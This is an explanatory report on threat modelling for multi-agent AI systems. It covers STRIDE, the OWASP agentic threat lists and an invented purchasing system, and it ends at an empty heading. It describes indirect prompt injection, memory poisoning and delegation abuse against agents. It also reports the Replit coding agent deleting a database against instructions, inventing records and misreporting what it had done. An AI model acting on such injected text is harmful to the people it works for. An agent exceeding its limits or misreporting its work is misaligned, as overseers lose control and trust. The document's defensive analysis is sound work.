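# Threat modelling for networks of AI agents: supervisors, marketplaces and the OWASP taxonomies

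## What a threat model is and what changes when agents interact

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. Security engineers prefer to do this early, while the design is still easy to change. The resulting threat model is a structured account of the system's assets, how they could be harmed, and the responses the owners have chosen.

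Threat modelling developed around software whose behaviour engineers had written out in advance. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. They connect these agents to phones, sensors and business applications, to one another, and to other companies' agents. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts open standards for agents, lists such connections in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. Threat modelling still applies to these networks, but some assumptions behind its usual techniques hold less well.

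### The four questions

Most current methods follow four questions. Shostack (2024) explains in *The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* why he settled on their wording, which he dates to work between 2006 and 2014, much of it at Microsoft.

- "What are we working on?" The answer is usually a sketch of the system, or of the part that the team is changing. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it invites a team to review everything that already exists, where changes cost most.
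- "What can go wrong?" The team collects threats here. The plain wording lets executives and engineers answer together, without first agreeing on a technical vocabulary.
- "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it (by dropping a feature, for example), transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Shostack does not ask how to fix the problem, since a fix is only one of these choices.
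- "Did we do a good job?" This covers whether the work found and dealt with real problems, and whether it was worth the time.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, changes the last question to ask whether the job was "good enough". Shostack accepts that this helps beginners, but thinks it distracts from improving over the years.

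Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, and notes that some security specialists use the word for the person behind the action. This report uses "adversary" for that person.

An asset is anything of value in the system that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists money, passwords and medical images, as well as customer trust and the availability of a service. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the integrity of instructions and of an agent's actions. A good entry in a threat model names the adversary, the conditions they need, the action, and the consequences for assets and users. Some entries have no adversary. Microsoft's guidance on AI also covers accidents, such as a user mistaking a wrong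 answer for expert judgement.

### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Threat modellers usually draw a system as a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (such as files and databases), data flows (data in motion) and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). It then adds trust boundaries, which are lines in a system across which data and requests should not be trusted without a check, such as the line between the public internet and a company's private network.

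Hernan and colleagues use the example of an invented company that collects sales files from its sales staff's laptops and analyses them on a server. In the first diagram, data flows into a database and nobody reads it. They insist on adding a reader, even though a designer might call the reader out of scope, because whoever reads the figures is part of the security problem. They also reduce the laptops to plain interactors outside the boundary. An adversary who controls a laptop can send the server anything without using the company's software, so there is little point in modelling how that software should behave.

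Reviewers can then check the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Each kind of threat would violate a property that the system should have.

| Threat | Meaning | Property under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation |
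| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system so that others cannot use it | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond one's own | Authorisation |

Hernan and colleagues check every process against all six STRIDE threat categories. They check data flows and data stores against tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors against spoofing and repudiation.

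The name STRIDE therefore covers both a list and a method for using it. The list is a threat taxonomy, which classifies kinds of threat so that reviewers know what to look for. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, has published newer taxonomies for AI agents. Going through a system element by element is a threat-modelling method, a procedure for finding and ranking the threats in that system. Critics who find STRIDE inadequate for agents sometimes mean the list and sometimes the method, and the two problems need different remedies.

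Hernan and colleagues did not claim that their procedure proves a system secure. They conceded that components that each resist spoofing may not resist it when combined, and that threats often appear only when systems are connected, because connecting them breaks their designers' assumptions. This matters for networks of agents, which consist largely of such connections.

### Agents and the ways they connect

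A language model on its own returns text, while an agent can also take actions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can write a travel plan and an agent that can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. The agent does this through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the software feeds back to the model in later steps or sessions.

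Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow someone other than its rightful user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the agent will process for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025). Microsoft (2025) counts the indirect form among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to the company.

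Two open standards carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents find one another, hand over tasks and exchange results. MCP's maintainers (2026) count close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, so a weakness in common MCP practice could affect many systems.

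The same protocols can serve different arrangements of agents. In one arrangement, a supervisor agent splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. A single organisation usually owns them all. The workers take instructions from the supervisor, so a corrupted supervisor can misdirect all of them. A corrupted worker does most of its damage through what it reports back.

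Among peers, no agent is in charge. The agents pass messages and divide the work between themselves, and the owner has no central point at which to inspect every decision. The owner can still set common rules and replace an agent that misbehaves.

In an open ecosystem, agents belong to different owners, who may never have dealt with one another. Their interests may conflict, as those of a buyer and a seller do over price. No owner can examine another's agent or switch it off. Kong and colleagues argue that work across organisations greatly enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an adversary can attempt an attack. They list leaks of private data, agents using false identities and denial of service among the results.

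### The purchasing system

Real deployments mix these arrangements, and so does the following invented example, the purchasing system. A company's staff ask for goods in a phone app. A supervisor agent takes each request and directs three worker agents:

- a search agent, which reads sellers' web pages and talks to seller agents that outside firms run;
- a document agent, which handles quotes and invoices with the help of a skill (an installable bundle of instructions, and often scripts) from a public marketplace;
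- a payment agent, which holds the credentials for the company's bank account.

A scanner in the warehouse reports deliveries. All four agents read and write one shared memory. A manager approves large payments using a summary the supervisor writes.

| Part | Who or what can influence its input | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Staff, or anyone holding a member of staff's phone | Orders in another person's name |
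| Supervisor agent | Staff requests, workers' reports, shared memory | Wrong tasks for every worker |
| Search agent | Any seller, any outside seller agent | False offers, and hostile text carried inwards |
| Document agent | Senders of documents, the author of the skill | Altered invoices, leaked files |
| Payment agent | The supervisor, shared memory | Money sent to the wrong party |
| Warehouse scanner | Warehouse staff, anyone who can reach its network | Payment for goods that never arrived |
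| Shared memory | All four agents | False notes that later tasks rely on |
| Manager | The supervisor's summary | Approval of a payment that the manager has misunderstood |

Some trust boundaries are easy to draw, such as those between the company and its sellers or between the scanner and the agents. The marketplace skill is harder to place because it runs inside the document agent, but strangers wrote it. The boundary therefore passes through a component that an ordinary diagram would show as a single circle. The shared memory is also hard to place because it sits wholly inside the company, yet the search agent can copy a seller's words into it and the payment agent can read them there.

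Hernan and colleagues advise modellers to merge similar elements if they use the same technology and sit within the same trust boundary. This reduces clutter in the sales-file server diagram, but here it would turn four agents into one. The diagram would no longer show its most useful fact, that the agent reading strangers' text and the agent holding the bank credentials are separate programs, and the company can give them separate rights.

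A complete threat entry for this system might describe a dishonest seller who plants text on a page that the search agent reads. The text leads the agent to record a false bank account in the shared memory. The payment agent later uses that record, and the company pays a stranger.

### Assumptions that weaken

A reviewer of ordinary software can usually read the order of steps from the code. Microsoft's guidance on AI contrasts such fixed paths with generative systems, which can respond differently to the same input on different runs. In the purchasing system, the supervisor decides for each request whether to search again, consult the memory or call for a payment. The participants can also change. Under A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents can delegate work to it based on that card without a person arranging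 it. The search agent may deal with a seller agent that did not exist when the team drew its diagram. A useful diagram for such a system shows every flow that the agents' permissions allow, including those nobody expects.

Variable behaviour also undermines the practice of ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft points out that a one-in-a-million fault may occur thousands of times a day in a global service, and recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to decide how to respond. One company's purchasing system handles far fewer interactions, so the argument from scale has little force there. An older argument from Hernan and colleagues is more relevant. They observed that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident still matters, because an attacker will deliberately create the conditions that trigger it. A seller, for example, can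 keep rewriting a web page until some wording works on the search agent.

The loss of separation between data and instructions is more fundamental. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can train models to favour developers' instructions, mark untrusted passages or scan for suspicious phrases, and some of these measures make attacks harder. David C still thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever find a comparable fix for prompt injection. Although this is a judgement about current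 models and not a proof, a designer would need a reason to assume otherwise.

He proposes treating the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an adversary tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The payment agent fits the description well, since it is authorised to move the company's money and the seller is not.

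This limits what a check at a trust boundary can achieve. Ordinary software can reject a malformed price or an oversized file there and store whatever passes as plain data. But a sentence on a seller's page can pass all such checks and still be taken as an instruction by each agent that reads it later, from the search agent to the supervisor to the payment agent that finds it in shared memory a week afterwards. Agent cards carry the same risk because their text enters a model's context, and the Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat them as untrusted input. Reviewers therefore have to track where text came from long after it has crossed the boundary.

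Ordinary threat modelling also assumes that a component does only what its developers built it to do. But a new skill can change what the document agent does without changing the agent's own code, and a component can do its intended job for the wrong person. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a practitioner's account, imagines a STRIDE review of a company's AI assistant. Every part passes because the mailbox requires authentication, the software filters the documents it retrieves, access to the model is controlled, and the tools are on an approved list. Yet EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that needed no click from the victim, worked by moving the system through individually legitimate steps.

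Schneider invented that review as an illustration, so it shows how a team could miss such an attack but not how often experienced teams do. He criticises how reviewers apply STRIDE, since the attack looks harmless if they take each component separately but not if they apply the same six categories to the whole path. Huang (2025) goes further in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, which introduces an alternative method called MAESTRO, and criticises the categories themselves because they do not explicitly cover interactions between agents, such as collusion over prices. The purchasing system partly supports both criticisms. The false bank account fits STRIDE's categories, because someone tampers with the memory and so gains the use of a privilege. But no category obviously covers two seller agents that both keep their prices high, since neither needs to fake an identity, alter a record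 or exceed its rights.

### What remains sound

The four questions stay the same when agents interact. Shostack designed them to apply to anything, including a walk across a busy street, and Microsoft describes threat modelling for AI as an extension of existing security practice. Many of the older threats also remain. A thief with a stolen phone can still place orders in its owner's name, and a forged message from the scanner is still spoofing. The tools that agents use also have ordinary software faults. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that some MCP implementations let an attacker's input reach places where code runs, and it classifies the resulting weaknesses as command and code injection, which are long-established categories.

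Old design principles become more important because they do not depend on the model reading its input correctly. Least privilege means giving each part only the rights it needs. "Assume breach" means designing each layer as though the others had already failed. David C likewise emphasises deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code outside the model that limits what the system can do. In the purchasing system, such code could sit between the payment agent and the bank and refuse payments to any account not on an approved list, whatever the agents had read. The July 2026 version of MCP makes such checks somewhat easier because each web request now names the tool it calls in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without interpreting the message itself. The manager's approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the manager sees only what the supervisor writes.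 It would be stronger if the manager also saw the seller's original quote and the bank details on file.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Taken strictly, this means the search agent should have no right that a seller lacks, because it reads sellers' text. The supervisor reads the search agent's reports, the payment agent acts on the supervisor's orders, and all of them read the same memory, so by the same reasoning none of them should be able to pay anyone.

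The company has to break that chain somewhere. It can let the search agent pass on only prices, quantities and item numbers, with no free text. Or it can leave the final authority to a person or a fixed program that works from records no seller can write to. Either choice gives up some of the flexibility that made the company want agents, since an unfamiliar seller with an unusual offer will have to wait for a human. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

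## The OWASP taxonomies and their alternatives

A team that has drawn the purchasing system and marked its trust boundaries still has to work out what could go wrong. Taxonomies offer a starting list, and several of those for AI agents come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who all hold leading posts in the project, reports that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services refer to this work in their own documents or products.

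OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community of volunteers, produces the documents. OWASP (2026) counted more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn in September 2026, though a much smaller group does the writing. Security vendors sponsor the project, and vendor staff help write the lists. OWASP says sponsors get no special say in its governance. The project's reviewers also include people from public bodies, such as Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute.

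### The documents in order

- February 2025: *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, the taxonomy on which the later agent documents build. Version 1.0 had fifteen threats, T1 to T15. Version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), came out in December and added T16 and T17.
- April 2025: OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies the taxonomy to real systems of several agents.
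- December 2025: the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries ASI01 to ASI10 (the letters stand for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative). OWASP (2025) offers it as a starting point for people who build agents, defend them or make decisions about them.
- August 2026: the third edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, that is, applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) gives attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk.
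- September 2026: the Agent Control Standard, which its developers donated to OWASP. It extends OWASP's guidance to runtime enforcement, meaning controls that act while an agent is working.
- November 2026: OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a technical guide to designing, deploying and testing agents, including systems of several agents.

The agentic Top 10 of December 2025 has "2026" in its title and appears to be the current edition. In mid-November 2026, the newest resources on OWASP's website were guides to data security and to securing agentic applications, and there was no new agentic list. OWASP launched the current list at a London summit and has scheduled another there for 9 December 2026, so a successor could appear soon.

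The AIVSS scoring system rates how serious a weakness in an AI system is. It has its own list of core agentic risks, which OWASP maps to the agentic Top 10 in an appendix. A team that says it "used the OWASP list" should therefore name the list and its version.

### The seventeen threats

OWASP recommends that each organisation choose its own threat-modelling method to use with the seventeen threats, and points to MAESTRO, Huang's layered method, for its agent-specific additions. It also provides six questions to help reviewers find the relevant threats: whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to function, and works with other agents. The last column of the table shows which question leads to each threat.

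| Threat | Plain definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false or malicious data in an agent's memory | Memory |
| T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets an agent to do harm with tools it may legitimately use | Tools |
| T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | Tools |
| T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts the computing power or services an agent needs | Tools |
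| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | A plausible falsehood from a model spreads, and later steps build on it | Memory |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects an agent's plans or objectives | Own steps |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | An agent takes harmful or forbidden actions to reach its goal | Own steps |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, or why | Own steps |
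| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or user, or steals an agent's identity | Authentication |
| T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | An attacker swamps reviewers until they approve without care | People |
| T11 Unexpected code attacks | An attacker gets an agent to write or run harmful code | Tools |
| T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into the messages between agents | Other agents |
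| T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring | Other agents |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An attacker exploits the way agents delegate to and trust one another | Other agents |
| T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses people's trust in an agent to mislead them | People |
| T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP or A2A | Tools |
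| T17 Supply chain compromise | A harmful model, library, tool or other component gets into an agent | Tools |

Analysts can use the questions to skip T1, T5, T12, T13 and T14 for a simple agent that keeps no memory and works alone. They can't skip any threats for the purchasing system, because the answer to every question is yes.

OWASP also leaves out threats that its other guides cover, such as ordinary web vulnerabilities, and tells readers to add them. The list's scope has changed between versions. In version 1.1, OWASP still explains that it added no new supply chain threat because the LLM Top 10 already covered it, but the table a few pages later includes one, T17. The explanation appears to be left over from version 1.0. Still, it shows that a threat may be missing from the list because another OWASP document covers it, not because OWASP considers it minor.

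T7 has a similar problem. OWASP's main table describes an agent that develops a harmful strategy without direct malicious input, but in the longer explanation, attackers may cause the behaviour through prompt injection. Two reviewers could each follow the document and still disagree about whether T7 needs an adversary.

### The ten agentic risks

The agentic Top 10 is shorter and groups the threats differently. The definitions below draw on Sotiropoulos's slides in *Agentic Security* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The last column pairs each risk with whichever of the seventeen threats has the closest definition. OWASP's own cross-references may differ.

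| Risk | Plain definition | Nearest threats |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Someone's text changes what an agent is trying to do | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent inherits or keeps more authority than its task needs | T3, T9 |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts, models or agents alter an agent's behaviour | T17 |
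| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False material in an agent's memory or current input steers what it does later | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents exchange messages without adequate encryption, authentication or checks on meaning | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault or attack spreads through linked agents and does more harm as it goes | T5, in part |
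| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust an agent too much | T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts harmfully while appearing legitimate | T13, T7 |

Some threats, such as resource overload (T4) and untraceability (T8), have no entry of their own in the shorter list, although AIVSS has one for untraceability. A team that checked the purchasing system against the Top 10 alone could easily forget to ask whether its logs would let an investigator trace a payment back to the web page that caused it. Overwhelming the human reviewer (T10) resembles ASI09 because both end in a bad approval, but T10 does not depend on misplaced trust. A manager who receives four hundred requests in an afternoon may distrust them all and still approve them. The attacks in T14 are spread over ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08.

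OWASP's own examples show that its categories overlap. An attacker put a destructive prompt into the code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update. The prompt did not work as intended. Version 1.1 of the taxonomy lists the incident under supply chain compromise (T17), but Sotiropoulos and colleagues, announcing both version 1.1 and the Top 10, use it as an example of tool misuse (ASI02). Both labels are reasonable, since the prompt arrived through the supply chain and told the agent to misuse its tools.

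Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP's taxonomy lists the incident under supply chain attacks, although OWASP itself attributes it to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the same incident under rogue agents.

OWASP maps prompt injection to six of its ten agentic risks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Counts of the same incidents by category could therefore differ widely, depending on whether people record how an attack began, which part of the system it used or what damage it did. A company can reduce this confusion by recording those facts in plain words before adding the OWASP codes.

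### Messages between agents

T12, T13 and T14 sort attacks by different features, so one fraud could fit all three. T12 is defined by what the attacker corrupts (communication), T13 by what does the damage (an agent), and T14 by who attacks (a person) and what they exploit (delegation and trust).

OWASP's scenarios for T12 cover two situations that need different defences. In the first, an attacker changes, delays or forges messages in the channel. If the scanner's delivery report were altered on its way to the supervisor, the supervisor could detect the change by checking a cryptographic signature. In the second, a genuine agent sends a false message. The search agent, though not compromised, might repeat a seller's lie about a discount, and its signature would be valid. OWASP recommends authenticating messages, which would catch the altered report, and validating their content, which is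 needed to catch the false discount.

OWASP also recommends requiring several agents to agree before the system makes a critical decision. This works only if the agents rely on different evidence. In the purchasing system, three agents could confirm false bank account details because all three had read them in shared memory.

ASI07 describes the weakness that makes such attacks possible: agents exchange messages without adequate protection. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's descriptor. Other agents accept it and send it instructions, which the attacker can read or change. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a security vendor's summary, distinguishes four layers at which this kind of attack can happen:

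- transport, where messages travel;
- routing, which determines where they go;
- discovery, through which agents find one another;
- semantics, or what the messages mean.

The vendor also mentions replay, in which an attacker resends an old message. Resending a genuine month-old instruction that let the payment agent pay a certain supplier could restore a permission that the company has since withdrawn.

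T16 concerns flaws in the protocols or in the software that implements them. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a malicious agent joins an A2A exchange and manipulates the consent step so that data is deleted without the user's consent. In another, an agent calls a tool on false assumptions because the tool's description in a registry is misleading. OWASP places T16 under the question about tools, even though its name includes "inter-agent". A reviewer who looked for threats between agents only under the question about other agents would miss it.

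### Delegation and trust

A review that examines each component separately is most likely to miss the threats in T14, because every agent involved may be working as its developers intended. In OWASP's agent delegation loop scenario, an attacker passes a request back and forth between interdependent agents. Each agent treats the request as already validated by another, and the system eventually grants access that no agent would have granted alone.

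The purchasing system could fail in this way without a loop. Suppose a seller asks the company to pay into a new account. The document agent checks that the invoice is well formed and passes it on. The supervisor treats this as confirmation that the seller's details are correct, and the payment agent treats the supervisor's order as proof of approval. No agent has checked the account, though each could point to an earlier check.

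OWASP recommends restricting delegation, authenticating agents to one another, monitoring their behaviour and dividing tasks so that an attacker cannot gain privileges across several agents. Authentication alone would not have stopped the payment, because every message came from the right agent. The team also has to record which agent is responsible for which check.

Another T14 scenario, which overlaps with T4, is a denial of service in which an attacker sends so many high-priority tasks that security agents cannot respond to real threats. OWASP considers agents more vulnerable to overload than standard LLM applications because they can start tasks, launch further processes and call other agents without direct human oversight, which multiplies the resources they use.

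### Rogue agents

Under T13, an adversary may introduce a malicious agent or take over a legitimate one. In one scenario, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with few privileges. Each gives a partial approval, and the transaction avoids the manual check it would have needed as a whole. In another, a compromised agent embeds an "infectious backdoor" in its output, and the agents that read the output adopt the malicious logic and pass it on.

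OWASP concedes that no cryptographic method yet exists to attest a language model, that is, to prove that the running model is the one its owner approved. It suggests hosting agents in a controlled environment, testing them with simulated attacks and monitoring their inputs and outputs. The company can do all of this for its own four agents but almost none of it for the sellers' agents, which run on other firms' computers. It can therefore only judge the sellers' agents by the messages they send and limit what those messages can cause.

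ASI10 is wider than T13 because its "rogue" agents include a company's own agent that goes wrong without outside interference, as well as an intruder's agent. Sotiropoulos's main example is Replit, where there was no attacker. Help Net Security adds that the agent disobeyed explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible.

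This distinction matters when a team investigates or repairs the damage. An intruder's agent leaves a point of entry to find and close, but there may be none if the company's own agent misbehaved, and removing that agent doesn't fix the conditions that let it act. The distinction matters less for containment. In the report that Help Net Security describes, OWASP argues that an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that were behind the Replit failure. A payment agent that can pay only approved accounts is less dangerous in both cases.

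OWASP's slides also mention collusion under ASI10, which defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals. The two seller agents that both keep their prices high fit no STRIDE category, and they don't meet this definition either, because they are doing what their owners want. They are still a problem for the buyer, and perhaps for a competition authority.

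### Cascading failures

ASI08 describes how harm spreads, whatever started it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of an attack. Other defence agents accept its warning and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network, causing an outage.

Of the seventeen threats, the closest to ASI08 (Cascading Failures) is T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks), which concerns false information from a model. In OWASP's example, an agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the mistake and act on it. This example needs no attacker, despite the threat's name. ASI08 is broader because it also covers the spread of malicious instructions and service failures.

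ASI08 describes how a failure spreads, so nearly any other entry can be its cause. "Cascading failure" is therefore a poor threat entry by itself. The team would need to say, for instance, that the search agent misreads a price per box as a price per item, that the supervisor orders twelve times too much, and that the shared memory keeps the wrong price for the next order. The team could then decide where to put a check.

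### How OWASP makes the lists

Experts decided the agentic Top 10 by consensus. OWASP credits more than a hundred experts, researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe an early public draft, thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Oracle and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos also lists JPMorgan, Airbus and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among the consultation's participants.

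Incidents helped to shape some entries more than others. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a real attack or failure for six of the ten, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. ASI07 and ASI08 are the two entries most specific to networks of agents, and the example for ASI10, Replit, involved a single agent. The public evidence behind the list at its launch was therefore much firmer for single agents than for interactions between them.

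Help Net Security reports that version 2.01 of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* now links published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk. Most of the new attack data come from coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. The data are therefore good evidence of how attackers target coding agents, but weaker evidence of how they target agents that negotiate and make payments.

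OWASP's LLM Top 10 of August 2026 was the first to use recorded incidents in its ranking. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs, which cites project co-founder Steve Wilson. Classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* explains that practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking and the sorted incidents 25 per cent, because the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' views.

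The incident record carries a quarter of the weight, which limits how far it can move an entry. If OWASP simply averaged positions in this proportion, a risk ranked tenth by voters and second in the incident record would come out eighth (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8), but it may have combined the scores in another way.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the resulting order:

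1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the stores from which a model retrieves documents)
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth place, a change supported by both the votes and the incident record. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

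The sharpest disagreement concerned prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP calls this a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to stop injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because there would also be few records if attacks were rare or poorly detected. For example, a company that pays a fraudulent invoice may never find out that text hidden on a web page caused the payment.

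### What a rank means

A high rank in the LLM list means that many practitioners think a risk deserves attention across the applications they know, though public incidents also influence the ranking somewhat. The rank does not measure the probability of an attack or the expected loss, and it cannot account for a particular design. Improper output handling ranks tenth, but it would be urgent for a company whose document agent passed text from invoices straight into a database command.

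The rankings in the agentic list deserve even more caution. OWASP has not reported a comparable weighting of these entries against incidents, and they overlap so much that their order has little practical meaning. For example, cascading failures (ASI08) are ranked eighth, but a cascade may start with a goal hijack, which is ranked first. A team can use the ten entries as a checklist and set priorities based on its own system.

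The division between the two lists is also hard to apply. The project leads told Help Net Security that the LLM list covers a model used as a component in an application, while the agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Yet the third entry in the LLM list, excessive agency, concerns what a model can do with tools and permissions. The purchasing system needs both lists because its document agent is partly a component that extracts figures from an invoice and partly an actor that installs a skill and writes to memory.

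### Adversary techniques, failures and controls

Other organisations classify different things. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government research centres, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of what adversaries do to AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS separates tactics, an adversary's aims at each stage, from techniques, the means of achieving them. An investigator can use it to set out an attack as a sequence.

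The Microsoft AI Red Team's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) classifies the ways an agentic system can fail. It separates security failures from safety failures, and new failures from older ones that agents make more serious. A safety failure may involve no adversary, as when an organisation loses knowledge because its staff have handed too much work to agents.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore organises its addendum on securing agentic AI around controls. The addendum, which the agency released for consultation in October 2025, supplements its guidelines on securing AI systems. It sets out measures that system owners can take from planning through to operation, so it is closer to a list of answers to "What are we going to do about it?" than to a list of threats.

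The purchasing system example shows how the schemes differ. In it, a false bank account passes from a seller's web page through the search agent and the shared memory to the payment agent.

| Scheme | What it classifies | How the event fits |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's seventeen threats | Threats to agents | T6 at the search agent, T1 in the memory, T2 at the payment agent |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Priority risks of agents | ASI01, ASI06 and ASI02 at the same three points |
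| OWASP's LLM Top 10 | Risks of a model in an application | Prompt injection and excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Adversaries' aims and techniques | Indirect prompt injection, then poisoning of the agent's memory, ending in financial harm |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Failures, with or without an adversary | A security failure: memory poisoning through text from an outside source |
| Singapore's addendum | Controls | Missing controls on what enters memory and on what the payment agent may do |

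If the payment were large enough to need the manager's approval, OWASP's T15 and ASI09 would also apply. OWASP gives similar examples for both. In the T15 example, an attacker gets an office assistant to replace a supplier's bank details, and the user makes the transfer. In the ASI09 example, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to declare a supplier's payment safe, and a finance employee approves it. OWASP classifies both by their last step, the misplaced trust, although the attacks began with injected text or a corrupted memory.

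The schemes agree fairly well on this event, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team sat on OWASP's review board. OWASP also maps its LLM list to ATLAS, to NIST's guidance and to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Such mappings help a company that already reports its risks in one of these vocabularies, but they also mean that if one group overlooked a kind of threat, the others may well have too.

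The differences between the schemes are clearer if the seller in the example is honest and the search agent misreads one digit of the account number, so that the money still goes to a stranger. ATLAS has no natural place for this event, since no adversary did anything. It could be classed as a safety failure in Microsoft's taxonomy, or as a falsehood that spread through memory in OWASP's lists, under T5 or ASI08. The controls change little, since a rule that the payment agent may pay only accounts on an approved list would have stopped the payment in either case.

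## Identity, messages and delegated authority

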